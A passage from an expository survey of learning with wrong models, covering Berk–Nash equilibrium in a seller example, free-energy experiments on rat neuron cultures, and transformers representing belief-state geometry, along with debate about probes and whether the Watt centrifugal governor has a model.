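The sum weights a hypothesis's errors by how often the agent takes each action, so errors about actions it never takes add nothing. Nash equilibrium differs only in its second condition, which requires correct beliefs. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the idea to agents whose actions also change the state of the world.

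For the seller, with σ as the share of periods at price 10, the sum is

½(1 − σ)(34 − u + 2v)² + ½σ(2 − u + 10v)².

Neither price alone can be an equilibrium, because a seller who always charges one comes to believe that the other would earn more. The seller must therefore use both, which is optimal only if their predicted revenues are equal: 2(u − 2v) = 10(u − 10v), or u = 12v. When σ is small, the sum is lowest at u = 40 and v = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ). These values satisfy u = 12v when σ = 1/36. In the unique equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes that the intercept is 40 and the slope 3.33.

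Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random shocks to the payoffs so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle, or determine which equilibrium it will reach if there are several. Their converse is weaker and applies only to equilibria whose closest hypotheses all agree about the actions in use. Each of these can be reached from some prior, provided that the agent may make mistakes that shrink over time.

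Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter proves a stronger result for the seller. If the seller maximises its immediate expected revenue, the share of periods at price 10 converges to 1/36 with probability one. The belief converges too, but the price doesn't, because small movements of the belief around the point of indifference keep changing which price looks better. Average revenue tends to 66.7, so the wrong model costs the seller about 2% of what it could earn.

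A model that is almost right can do far more damage than that. The chapter describes a result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii about a person who learns their own ability by attempting tasks. The chance of success is effort × ability + luck, and the person slightly underestimates luck. As they become surer of their ability, they try less hard because they have less to learn. At low effort, most successes come from luck, and the person credits the unexpected ones to ability. Their belief converges to the highest ability they consider possible, whatever their true ability and however small their error about luck.

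### If the truth has some prior weight

Suppose the seller also gives a prior weight of w to the true hypothesis, (42, 4). Its model then gives any sequence of sales at least w times the true probability. Surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, so the seller's total lifetime surprise can exceed that of an agent who knows the truth by at most ln(1/w), whatever prices it charges. For w = 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats. The misspecified seller has an excess surprise of 0.52 nats per period in equilibrium, so its total excess passes that limit in nine periods and keeps growing.

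The first few periods at price 10 would now end the cycle. Sales of about 2 are overwhelming evidence against (40, 3), which predicts 10, and the earlier sales of 34 at the low price contradict the other hypotheses that predict 2. Only (42, 4) fits both. The seller would then return to a price of 2 and stay there, consistent with Nyarko's result that the price converges to the best one when the model is correct.

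An agent whose model includes the truth can still hold false beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo show that an equilibrium under a correct model is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent is right about the results of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the results of others. The constantly tumbling bacterium was in this position. Jin finds that cycles can persist under a correct model with a continuum of hypotheses, but only if the truth belongs to an exceptional set with prior probability zero.

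### What the seller could notice

The seller could not tell from Bayes' rule that its model leaves out the truth. The rule compares hypotheses only with one another, and their probabilities always add up to one, so the least bad hypothesis ends up with nearly all the probability. Seeking information would not help either, because a seller that is almost certain of (40, 3.33) expects to learn almost nothing from its next sale at either price.

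The seller could notice that its model is wrong by comparing its sales with its predictions. At price 10 it expects to sell 6.7 units and sells about 2, which is 4.7 standard deviations too few. At price 2 it expects to sell 33.3 and sells 34 on average. That gap is smaller than the noise in a single period, but after 36 periods it equals four standard errors.

The same seller would find nothing wrong in its accounts. Its model predicts average revenue of 66.7, and its actual average is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, which is also 66.7. The two match because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted sales, multiplied by price, average out to zero, and sales multiplied by price is revenue. A seller that tracked only its revenue would be satisfied with its model indefinitely. *Mislearning from Censored Data* discusses in general terms this kind of failure to notice errors. The 2018 paper cites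 an explanation by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein for why people keep theories that would look infinitely less likely than the truth if they considered all their data. Under the wrong theory, a coarse summary of the data seems to be enough to make a decision, and that summary may contain no sign of the error.

Automated checks also depend on the choice of summary. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for models written as simulation programs. One neural network compresses simulated data into a few summary numbers, and another infers the model's parameters from them. Training also pushes these summaries towards a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and requires no examples from the true process. The method raises an alarm if the summaries of real data fall outside that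 distribution.

They chose this approach because inferences from a wrong model can look legitimate. The usual check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data, so it relies on those same inferences. In a test on reaction times, the true process included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, but the model did not. Two inference methods that had agreed closely when the model was correct gave considerably different answers.

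A check of this kind would miss the seller's error if it looked at one price at a time. The seller's hypotheses allow average sales from 26 to 34 at the low price and from −2 to 10 at the high price, and the true averages of 34 and 2 lie within these ranges. But no hypothesis gives both averages, because any that gives 34 at the low price gives 10 at the high price.

Another way to detect a wrong model is to test it against a rival. In Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an agent acts on one model and switches when the data become sufficiently more probable under another. If the seller's rival model contained only the truth, a typical run of 36 periods in equilibrium would be more than 100 million times as probable under the rival as under the seller's own model. Ba proves that a wrong model can withstand every possible rival only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium,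 in which the model perfectly predicts the results of the agent's own actions, and the agent has some chance of staying in that equilibrium. The agent's beliefs must also start out close to it. Extreme pessimists about the stock market meet these conditions because they never invest and so never see the returns, whereas extreme optimists invest and see that their model is wrong.

Overconfidence can persist in the same way. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's chapter, with numbers added here for illustration, a freelancer's output is (ability + effort) × return + noise. The true ability and return are both 1, but the freelancer is sure that ability is 2 and estimates only the return. Effort a costs a²/2, so the freelancer's best effort equals the estimated return. At effort a, an estimate of (1 + a)/(2 + a) matches the average output. Effort and this estimate are equal at about 0.618. The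 freelancer then expects an average output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which is also the true average, 1.618 × 1.

While effort stays at 0.618, comparing output with predictions can't reveal the mistake, and the freelancer works too little because work seems to pay badly. An effort of 1 would reveal it, because output would average 2, while the model predicts 1.85.

### Data that a wrong model selects

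An agent that picks its own data relies on its model twice, first to choose what to observe and then to interpret it. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how the two uses interact when the model is wrong. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation the model allows, and f̂ the one the agent has learned. The average squared error, over the situations in which the agent will use its model, splits into three parts:

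E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

The first part is the error built into the model, and the second is due to the particular data the agent learned from. The third is positive if the two errors tend to point the same way, which Tang and colleagues call *amplification*, and negative if they tend to cancel.

Suppose the seller cares equally about accurate predictions at both prices. The best hypothesis is (39, 3.5), which predicts sales of 32 at the low price and 4 at the high price. The true averages are 34 and 2, so its average squared error is 4. A seller that has only ever charged 2 believes (40, 3), which predicts 34 and 10. Its average squared error is 32, of which 4 is built into the model, 20 comes from having data from only one price, and 8 is amplification. Even the best hypothesis overestimates sales at the high price, and data from the low price push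 that estimate further up.

Tang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing experiments that scores each one on how much information it should give about the model's parameters, how well it represents the situations that matter, and how far its influence should counteract the model's error. In their tests, the rule gave better predictions than rules without the third score. The learner has to approximate that score because the model's error depends on a true function the learner doesn't know.

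Representative data can also be expensive. If the seller charged each price half the time, its model's average squared error would fall from 32 to 4, and the model would correctly favour the low price. But the seller would earn 24 less per period than if it always charged 2.

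## Neurons and a transformer trained on signals from a known source

Most of the agents so far stored their models as explicit probabilities, which researchers could read directly. Living neurons and ordinary neural networks don't, but researchers who built the generative process themselves know what there was to learn, so they can still investigate what such a learner has acquired. Two groups did this, one with rat neurons in a dish and one with a small transformer, a neural network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. In both experiments the learner's output has no effect on the source of its signals, so its Markov blanket consists only of sensory states.

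### Two hidden signals in a dish

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor. After about ten days, the cells had formed a network that responded to electrical pulses.

The generative process was a computer program with two external states, which the paper calls sources. Each second, each source was on or off with probability one half, independently of the other. The program then set each of 32 stimulating electrodes to "on", which delivered a pulse, or "off". Each of the 16 "left" electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25. For the 16 "right" electrodes, these probabilities were reversed.

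| Source 1 | Source 2 | Average pulses, left group | Average pulses, right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 16 | 16 |
| on | off | 12 | 4 |
| off | on | 4 | 12 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Separating the sources is like following one voice at a party where two people are talking. Each culture went through 100 sessions over about 14 hours. Each session had 256 seconds of stimulation and 244 seconds of rest, and every session used the same random sequence.

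The researchers counted the spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each stimulus, because most spikes that a pulse triggers directly occur earlier. An electrode counted as preferring source 1 if it recorded, on average, at least half a spike more when only source 1 was on than when only source 2 was on. A typical culture had 17 electrodes that preferred source 1, 15 that preferred source 2 and 12 with no preference. Over the sessions, the first group came to respond strongly when source 1 was on and weakly when it was off, and the second group did the same for source 2. Nobody rewarded the cells or signalled which source was active. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need to change their strength, reduced the effect.

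Most of the control recordings came from earlier work reported in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015). *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then compared the cells' responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and the 2023 paper added a forecast.

### Predicting ninety sessions from ten

Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as two units, one for each group of source-preferring electrodes. With oᵢ for the state of stimulating electrode i, a unit's activity x, between 0 and 1, is

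x = sig(Σᵢ Wᵢ oᵢ + h), where sig(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The W's are connection strengths and h is a firing threshold. The activity equation descends the gradient of a cost function that has the same form as the variational free energy of a POMDP with two on-off hidden states. Activity therefore corresponds to the belief about the sources, connection strengths to the belief about how the sources are mixed, and the threshold to the prior probability that a source is on.

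The same cost function supplies a learning rule, under which each connection settles at

W = logit(⟨x o⟩ / ⟨x⟩) − logit(⟨(1 − x) o⟩ / ⟨1 − x⟩),

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] and the brackets are averages over time. The first ratio is how often the electrode is on while the unit is active, and the second is how often it is on while the unit is silent. Suppose a unit tracks source 1 perfectly. A left electrode is then on 87.5% of the time while the unit is active and 12.5% of the time while it is silent, which gives a connection of 3.89. A right electrode is on 62.5% and 37.5% of the time, which gives 1.02. With these connections and the matching threshold, 12 left pulses and 4 right pulses bring the unit's total input to 11.5, so its activity is almost 1. With 4 left pulses and 12 right pulses the total is −11.5, and the activity is almost 0. This is Bayes' rule in log odds, applied as if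 the electrodes were independent once source 1 is known.

A culture has to develop these connections. Its connections affect how it responds, and its responses change its connections, so a slight initial preference can grow, as it did for the two clones of the centre corridor in the W-maze.

Isomura and colleagues estimated the thresholds and the starting connections from the first ten sessions. They then ran the equations forward without using any further recordings, calculating responses from the predicted connections and new connections from the predicted responses. By the final session, the predicted connection strengths were within 4% of those estimated from the recordings, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses. The connections also came to reflect the true mixing, with source 1 linked mainly to the left electrodes and source 2 to the right.

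The researchers changed the mixing in some cultures. Free energy fell faster without mixing. With equal mixing, every electrode copies each source half the time, so any pattern of pulses is as likely when only source 1 is on as when only source 2 is on, and no learner could tell these two states apart.

Several choices made the forecast easier. The predicted sessions repeated the sequence from the first ten. The researchers grouped the electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions, so later data helped determine which electrodes' responses the model had to predict. They also gave the model two hidden states because they knew there were two sources. The neurons' connections show how the culture related 32 inputs to two known causes, but they cannot show that the culture had discovered there were two.

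### Drugs that change excitability

If the threshold encodes a prior, changing the cells' excitability should have the same effect as changing the prior. Isomura and colleagues first simulated this. The model learned to separate the sources when the prior probability of a source being on was 0.5, as in the true process, but learned much less well when it was 0.8 or 0.2.

They then added drugs to the cultures before training. Bicuculline makes the cells more excitable by blocking receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Diazepam strengthens inhibition. Average responses were 3.7 spikes per trial with bicuculline, 3.0 without a drug and 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs reduced the cells' preference for one source over the other, as the simulations had predicted. The connections still became more selective, but less so than in untreated cultures.

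A prior of 0.8 adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to a unit's total input. That is small compared with the 11.5 in the worked example, so the prior would barely affect a network that already had the ideal connections, but it matters more while the connections are weak. The drug results are also less specific than the forecast, because any theory in which learning needs moderate activity would predict that both drugs impair learning.

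### Whether the neurons infer

The free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so Isomura and colleagues concede that a mapping between neural and Bayesian quantities does not validate the principle, and they rely on the forecast as their evidence. *Neurons are potential statisticians* likewise calls it a "mathematical truism" that an agent minimising free energy can perform Bayesian inference, and treats how brains might do this as a separate question.

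The forecast could have failed, so it is a real test of two equations, one for activity and one for the change in connections. The activity equation is a standard model of a neuron. The learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together (Hebbian learning) and includes a term that keeps the strengths within bounds. A researcher with no interest in free energy could write down the same equations and make exactly the same predictions without saying that the cells infer anything. No recording of the cells' activity could therefore favour one description over the other.

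The Bayesian account explains why both equations should come from one function. It also gives a reason for the bounding term, since simpler Hebbian rules correspond to biased priors and, according to earlier work the paper cites, cannot separate the sources. Researchers could test whether the cultures follow this particular rule by fitting several learning rules to the same ten sessions and comparing their forecasts.

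Some descriptions of the result go much further. In a press release from RIKEN (2023), the Japanese institute where he works, Isomura calls the principle "the self-organizing principle of biological neural networks". A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. The experiment used a single-layer model and two sources that had no memory from one second to the next.

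A follow-up, *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), used the same method to split free energy into complexity minus accuracy. Both rose across sessions, but accuracy rose more, so free energy fell. These quantities come from the fitted model, so they depend on the same disputed interpretation of neural activity as belief.

### A three-state process and a triangle of beliefs

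A trained transformer, unlike a culture of neurons, can be inspected completely. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained one on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then outputs a symbol. State 1 outputs A with probability 0.85 and B and C with probability 0.075 each. In the same way, state 2 mostly outputs B and state 3 mostly outputs C.

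The network sees only the symbols and learns only to predict the next one. An ideal predictor would know the process's probabilities and update a belief state after each symbol, as the agent in the W-maze did, though without actions:

| Symbols so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
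| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

After "A, B" the next symbol is B with probability 0.504 and A with probability 0.348. After "B, A" these probabilities are swapped. A predictor that only counted symbols would make the same prediction in both cases. A predictor that used only the most recent symbol would also fail, since "A" and "B, A" lead to different predictions.

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle near the first corner, with about 35% of the original area. Seeing a B or a C does the same near the other corners. Each further symbol shrinks these triangles again, so the beliefs that sequences of symbols can produce form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself.

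The process is always in one of its three states, and so at a corner, but the observer's belief never reaches one. Even an endless run of A's raises the probability of state 1 only to 0.989, because the process could always have just moved. If a network predicts well, its activations should therefore resemble the fractal rather than three separate points.

### Finding the fractal in the network

The transformer had four layers and represented each position in a sequence with 64 numbers, its activations. Shai and colleagues calculated the exact belief state b for every input sequence, then used linear regression to find the single matrix M and vector c that best fit b ≈ M a + c, where a is the list of activations. The activations projected in this way closely reproduced the fractal.

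The fractal is unlikely to come from a regression with too much freedom, because M and c contain only 195 numbers and there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten symbols. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map to 20% of the data, it still produced the fractal for the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

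In the Mess3 process, however, each belief gives a different prediction for the next symbol, so the network might represent only that prediction, and a map could still recover the belief from it. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that outputs two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where this cycle begins, the first bit doesn't change the prediction for the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the third bit depends on both, so a predictor that discarded the first bit would predict the third less accurately.

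This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer had lost some distinctions between beliefs that aren't needed to predict the next symbol. The task doesn't require linear encoding, since a hand-built transformer solves it perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

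Many hidden Markov models can generate the same symbols, and Shai and colleagues expect the network to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal one. If a programmer had added the lamp from world C to the process, the network should not represent it.

### What a linear probe can prove

Researchers call a map like M a *probe*. A network's activations are a function of the input symbols, so they can't contain information that the symbols lack, and a powerful enough probe could calculate the beliefs from the symbols alone. Success with a linear probe is more informative, but the network might still not use what the probe finds.

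*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the idea on small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. When the symbols were fairly informative about the state, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with R² = 0.925. But a probe of an untrained transformer did almost as well, and a probe that received only the last four symbols did slightly better, so the high score was not evidence that training had created belief states. By contrast, the untrained networks of Shai and colleagues did not show the Mess3 fractal. Reproducing the fractal's fine detail is harder than getting a high average score, and Mess3 beliefs also depend on a long stretch of past symbols because its states tend to persist.

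X also intervened on the trained networks by replacing an activation with one typical of a particular hidden state, which should make the network predict that state's symbols. In the most informative condition, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and that state's true symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while an activation typical of the wrong state increased it to 0.938. This selectivity disappeared when the symbols carried little information about the state.

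Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, applied a similar test to the original Mess3 network. They changed its activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the output changed to the predictions that belief implies. When they fitted the probe with the ordinary regression that Shai and colleagues had used, the output barely changed, so the network hardly used the directions that had produced the near-perfect fractal.

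The reason lies in how regression distributes its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the belief, var is the direction's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. If a direction has a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of only 10⁻⁶, its weight is 100. A penalty with λ/n = 0.001 reduces the weight to 0.001. On the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Since such a direction hardly varies, the network has little use for it.

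Adding a penalty changed the result:

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions chosen for their effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Testing the probe on held-out sequences did not expose the problem, because ordinary regression still read beliefs more accurately on them. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty size by its effect on steering, so the low steering error is partly due to selection. But they fitted each candidate probe only to read beliefs, and the best one lay fairly close to the directions chosen for their effect.

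The network therefore uses a representation of belief, but the triangle that affects its output is visibly distorted. Part of the near-perfect picture's precision came from directions that the network does not use.

### How the network updates its beliefs

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, and each update starts from the previous result. A transformer's attention mechanism instead processes all earlier positions at once and sums a weighted contribution from each. The 2024 experiment did not test how a transformer could carry out these Bayesian updates. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of a one-layer transformer trained on the same family of processes.

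They found one fractal after the attention step, which did not match the true beliefs, and another after the rest of the layer, which did. The first fits a formula in which each symbol independently corrects the starting belief, with an influence that fades with distance. With the probabilities above, the influence is multiplied by 0.85 at each step. An A raises the belief in state 1 by 0.517 and lowers the beliefs in states 2 and 3 by 0.258 each. One step later, these corrections are 0.439 and 0.220.

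For "A, A", the sum gives state 1 a "probability" of 0.333 + 0.439 + 0.517 = 1.289 and the other states −0.145 each. For "A, B", it gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, while the exact belief is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. These sums are not probability distributions, because each symbol's correction is calculated separately, without the information already provided by the other symbols. The part of the layer after attention converts them into something close to the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights and the first fractal from the formula, and the trained network matched both. This match is evidence about the steps of the calculation, which a probe of the final activations could not provide.

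### Beliefs without a finite set of hidden states

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, outputs four symbols, 0 to 3. An ideal predictor needs to remember only two numbers, x and z, which give a point in a disc of radius 1. The predictor starts at the centre. The next symbol is 0 with probability (1 + 0.275z)/4, and after a 0 the point moves to

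z′ = (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z), x′ = −0.962x/(1 + 0.275z).

The rule for symbol 1 replaces 0.275 with −0.275, and the rules for symbols 2 and 3 are the same with x and z exchanged. At the centre, all four symbols are equally likely. A 0 then moves the point to z = 0.275 and raises the chance of another 0 from 0.25 to 0.269.

These equations describe measurements on a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, which is why the paper calls the representation "quantum". The network itself is an ordinary program trained on ordinary symbols. In a model with three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Here they lie in a disc, where every point on the edge is like one of those corners, and no finite set of hidden states can supply that many. A network can still store two real numbers and update them by a rule of this kind.

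In both transformers and recurrent networks trained on the Bloch Walk, a linear map from the activations recovered the correct points of the disc. The similarities between pairs of recovered points matched the true ones with an R² between 0.99 and 1. The beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers the last three symbols fitted the activations much worse (R² between 0.42 and 0.56), even though they have many more dimensions. Untrained networks also gave a poor fit. The trained networks also learned the geometry of a third process, which has a three-dimensional description but no finite quantum one.

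Jaeger's observable operator models, which leave out hidden causes, are of this general kind. In such cases a belief state is only a compact summary of what the past implies about the future, not a probability distribution over hidden states. It would make little sense to ask whether the network's hidden states match those of the process, because there is no smallest finite set of classical states. The evidence for these representations comes from linear maps and does not show which directions the networks use. The finding also doesn't provide a shortcut to quantum computing, because the number of dimensions a network needs can grow exponentially with the number of qubits.

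### Worlds with parts, and ordinary text

The number of combinations of hidden states grows quickly with the number of independent parts in a process. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. The network received only one symbol per step, from a vocabulary of 432, and nothing indicated that each symbol combined the outputs of five processes. A belief about all five together varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. During training the network's activations shrank to about ten dimensions, although it had room for many more.

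When the researchers made the parts slightly dependent on one another, separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still learned the separate beliefs early in training and added dimensions only later. This suggests that training favours a simple model with separate parts even when the parts are slightly dependent. However, each part's belief in these processes corresponds to one prediction for that part's next output, so the result does not repeat the three-bit test of whether networks keep information beyond the next symbol.

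Natural language offers no exact belief states to compare a network with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by using a Markov chain, chosen by the researchers, to subtly steer a language model as it writes ordinary-looking text. Transformers trained on this text also represented beliefs about the planted variable. The variable's own geometry, a ring, was present in the activations but did not dominate them.

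Researchers have also looked for beliefs in large models they did not train. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives such models sequences from hidden Markov processes and repeats the probe with shuffled beliefs, because a probe flexible enough to fit any target could also score well on unseen examples. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained model for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without knowing in advance which hidden variables they might represent. It reports some candidates but calls its findings preliminary, and leaves open whether models represent beliefs this way about things like a word's grammatical role.

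## What behaviour reveals about a model: a steam governor and a general agent

Shai and colleagues could read their transformer's activations, but an observer often has only a system's behaviour to go on. It is hard to infer a model from behaviour, even when the system is a very simple controller. In the eighteenth century James Watt fitted steam engines with a *centrifugal governor*, a device that keeps a flywheel turning at a nearly constant speed. Philosophers and active-inference researchers still disagree about whether the governor has a model of the engine.

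### Two balls on a spindle

The engine turns a flywheel, which is connected by gears to a vertical spindle. Two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. The rising arms move a linkage that closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. The arms then drop and the valve opens again.

Let ψ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the flywheel. A dot marks a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. A standard description of the engine and governor is

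ψ̈ = n²ω² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ̇

I ω̇ = k cos ψ − G

In the first line, the spin throws the balls outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction damps their motion. Here n is the gear ratio, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, b is the friction and m is the mass of a ball. In the second line, steam drives the flywheel with a torque k cos ψ against the load G, and I is the flywheel's inertia.

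The machine is in a steady state when cos ψ = G/k and n²ω² = g/(l cos ψ). If the load is half the greatest torque the engine can produce, the arms settle at 60 degrees. If the load then rises by 10%, the arms settle at 56.6 degrees and the engine runs 4.7% slower. The governor therefore reduces changes in speed but does not eliminate them.

### Van Gelder's argument

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous outside engineering with *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). The paper contrasts the governor with an imaginary device that uses symbols for speed and steam pressure. This device repeatedly measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no symbols and no separate steps of measuring and calculating, because its arms and the engine influence each other continuously.

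Van Gelder objected to saying that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, because the two correspond reliably only when the machine has settled. While the engine speeds up or slows down, the arms lag behind, so the same angle can go with different speeds. The equations also explain everything the governor does, and the word "represents" adds nothing to them. Van Gelder thought that minds might be more like the governor than like its calculating rival. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he put this as a slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

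Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed. The valve cannot respond to the speed directly, so the arms turn it into a position that can move a linkage. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) also argues that a dynamical system can represent things. It argues that most of the discomfort with calling the governor's arms a representation arises because every part acts on the next by force. The arms push the linkage, whereas people usually think of a representation as something that a user reads.

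### A generative model written for the governor

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that anyone who wants to can describe the governor as an active inference agent. Its observation is the angle of its own arms, and its action changes the speed of the engine. They wrote this model for it:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

The hidden state x stands for whatever in the engine produces the angle, x′ is its rate of change, and z and w are noise. The number α sets how quickly x returns to ψ₀, the angle at which the arms balance the present load. Apart from a constant, the free energy is

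F = ½ [π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²],

where μ and μ′ are the beliefs about x and x′, and π_z and π_w are the precisions of the two noise terms.

Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large. The second part of F then outweighs the first, so the belief μ goes to ψ₀ almost at once and stays there whatever the arms do. Only action can lower F any further, and the action a changes at the rate

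ȧ = −(∂ψ/∂a) π_z (ψ − ψ₀),

where ∂ψ/∂a is how much the angle rises with the action. They set ∂ψ/∂a to sin ψ₀ and π_z to k/I, which gives

ȧ = −(k sin ψ₀ / I)(ψ − ψ₀).

Near equilibrium, this approximates the engine's own equation, I ω̇ = k cos ψ − G. If the arms are above ψ₀, the observation exceeds the prediction, and the "agent" reduces the error by slowing the engine.

The mathematics is correct, but the model owes more to the person writing it than to the governor. The belief never responds to an observation, so the "inference" consists of holding one fixed expectation. The sensor's precision, which should belong to the agent's model, is k/I, a property of the engine. In the model, a heavier flywheel therefore makes the sensor noisier, although the flywheel's weight doesn't affect how the arms respond to the spindle.

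The derivation also recovers only the equation for the engine's speed. The equation for the arms still comes from mechanics, and it determines whether the governor works. Near equilibrium, the two mechanical equations imply that the speed settles only if b/m is greater than 2G/(Iω₀), where ω₀ is the equilibrium speed. If friction, which does not appear in the generative model, is lower than that, small disturbances grow into wider and wider swings.

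Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the device, because the noise terms and the choice of a large α represent an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They compare this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying the right force. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. If virtually any system can be described this way, then being able to describe a brain this way explains little about brains. Still, they value the description as a common mathematical language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

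The forum post *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* questions even that use. A thermostat has a metal coil that moves with the temperature and switches on a heater at a set point. One can describe the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but the post argues that it is easier to understand as a feedback control system. That is hard to dispute for a single thermostat. The active inference description could be useful only where it connects the device to something else.

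### Having a model and being one

An agent built with pymdp has a model, because its transition probabilities are stored in an array in its memory. A programmer can change the agent's plans by editing this array, without modifying its environment, but changing the governor's "sensor precision" requires modifying the engine.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) gives the governor an intermediate status, in which it does not have a model but can *be* one to an outside observer. There is some truth in this, because the angle at which the arms settle depends on the load, so an engineer could use the governor, unlike the electron, as a gauge.

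The paper suggests that the difference matters for imagination, voluntary action, thinking about what could have happened instead, and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. A governor's arms respond to the engine's current load, and nothing in the device can represent a load that the engine might have carried. The paper also proposes a test, under which one may claim that a system has a model if the claim leads to predictions that nobody would have made without it. The model that Baltieri and colleagues wrote for the governor fails this test, since they chose its constants to reproduce an equation that engineers already had.

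### What the good regulator theorem proves

People who think that every successful controller must have a model often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. Its theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to the system's state, and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy.

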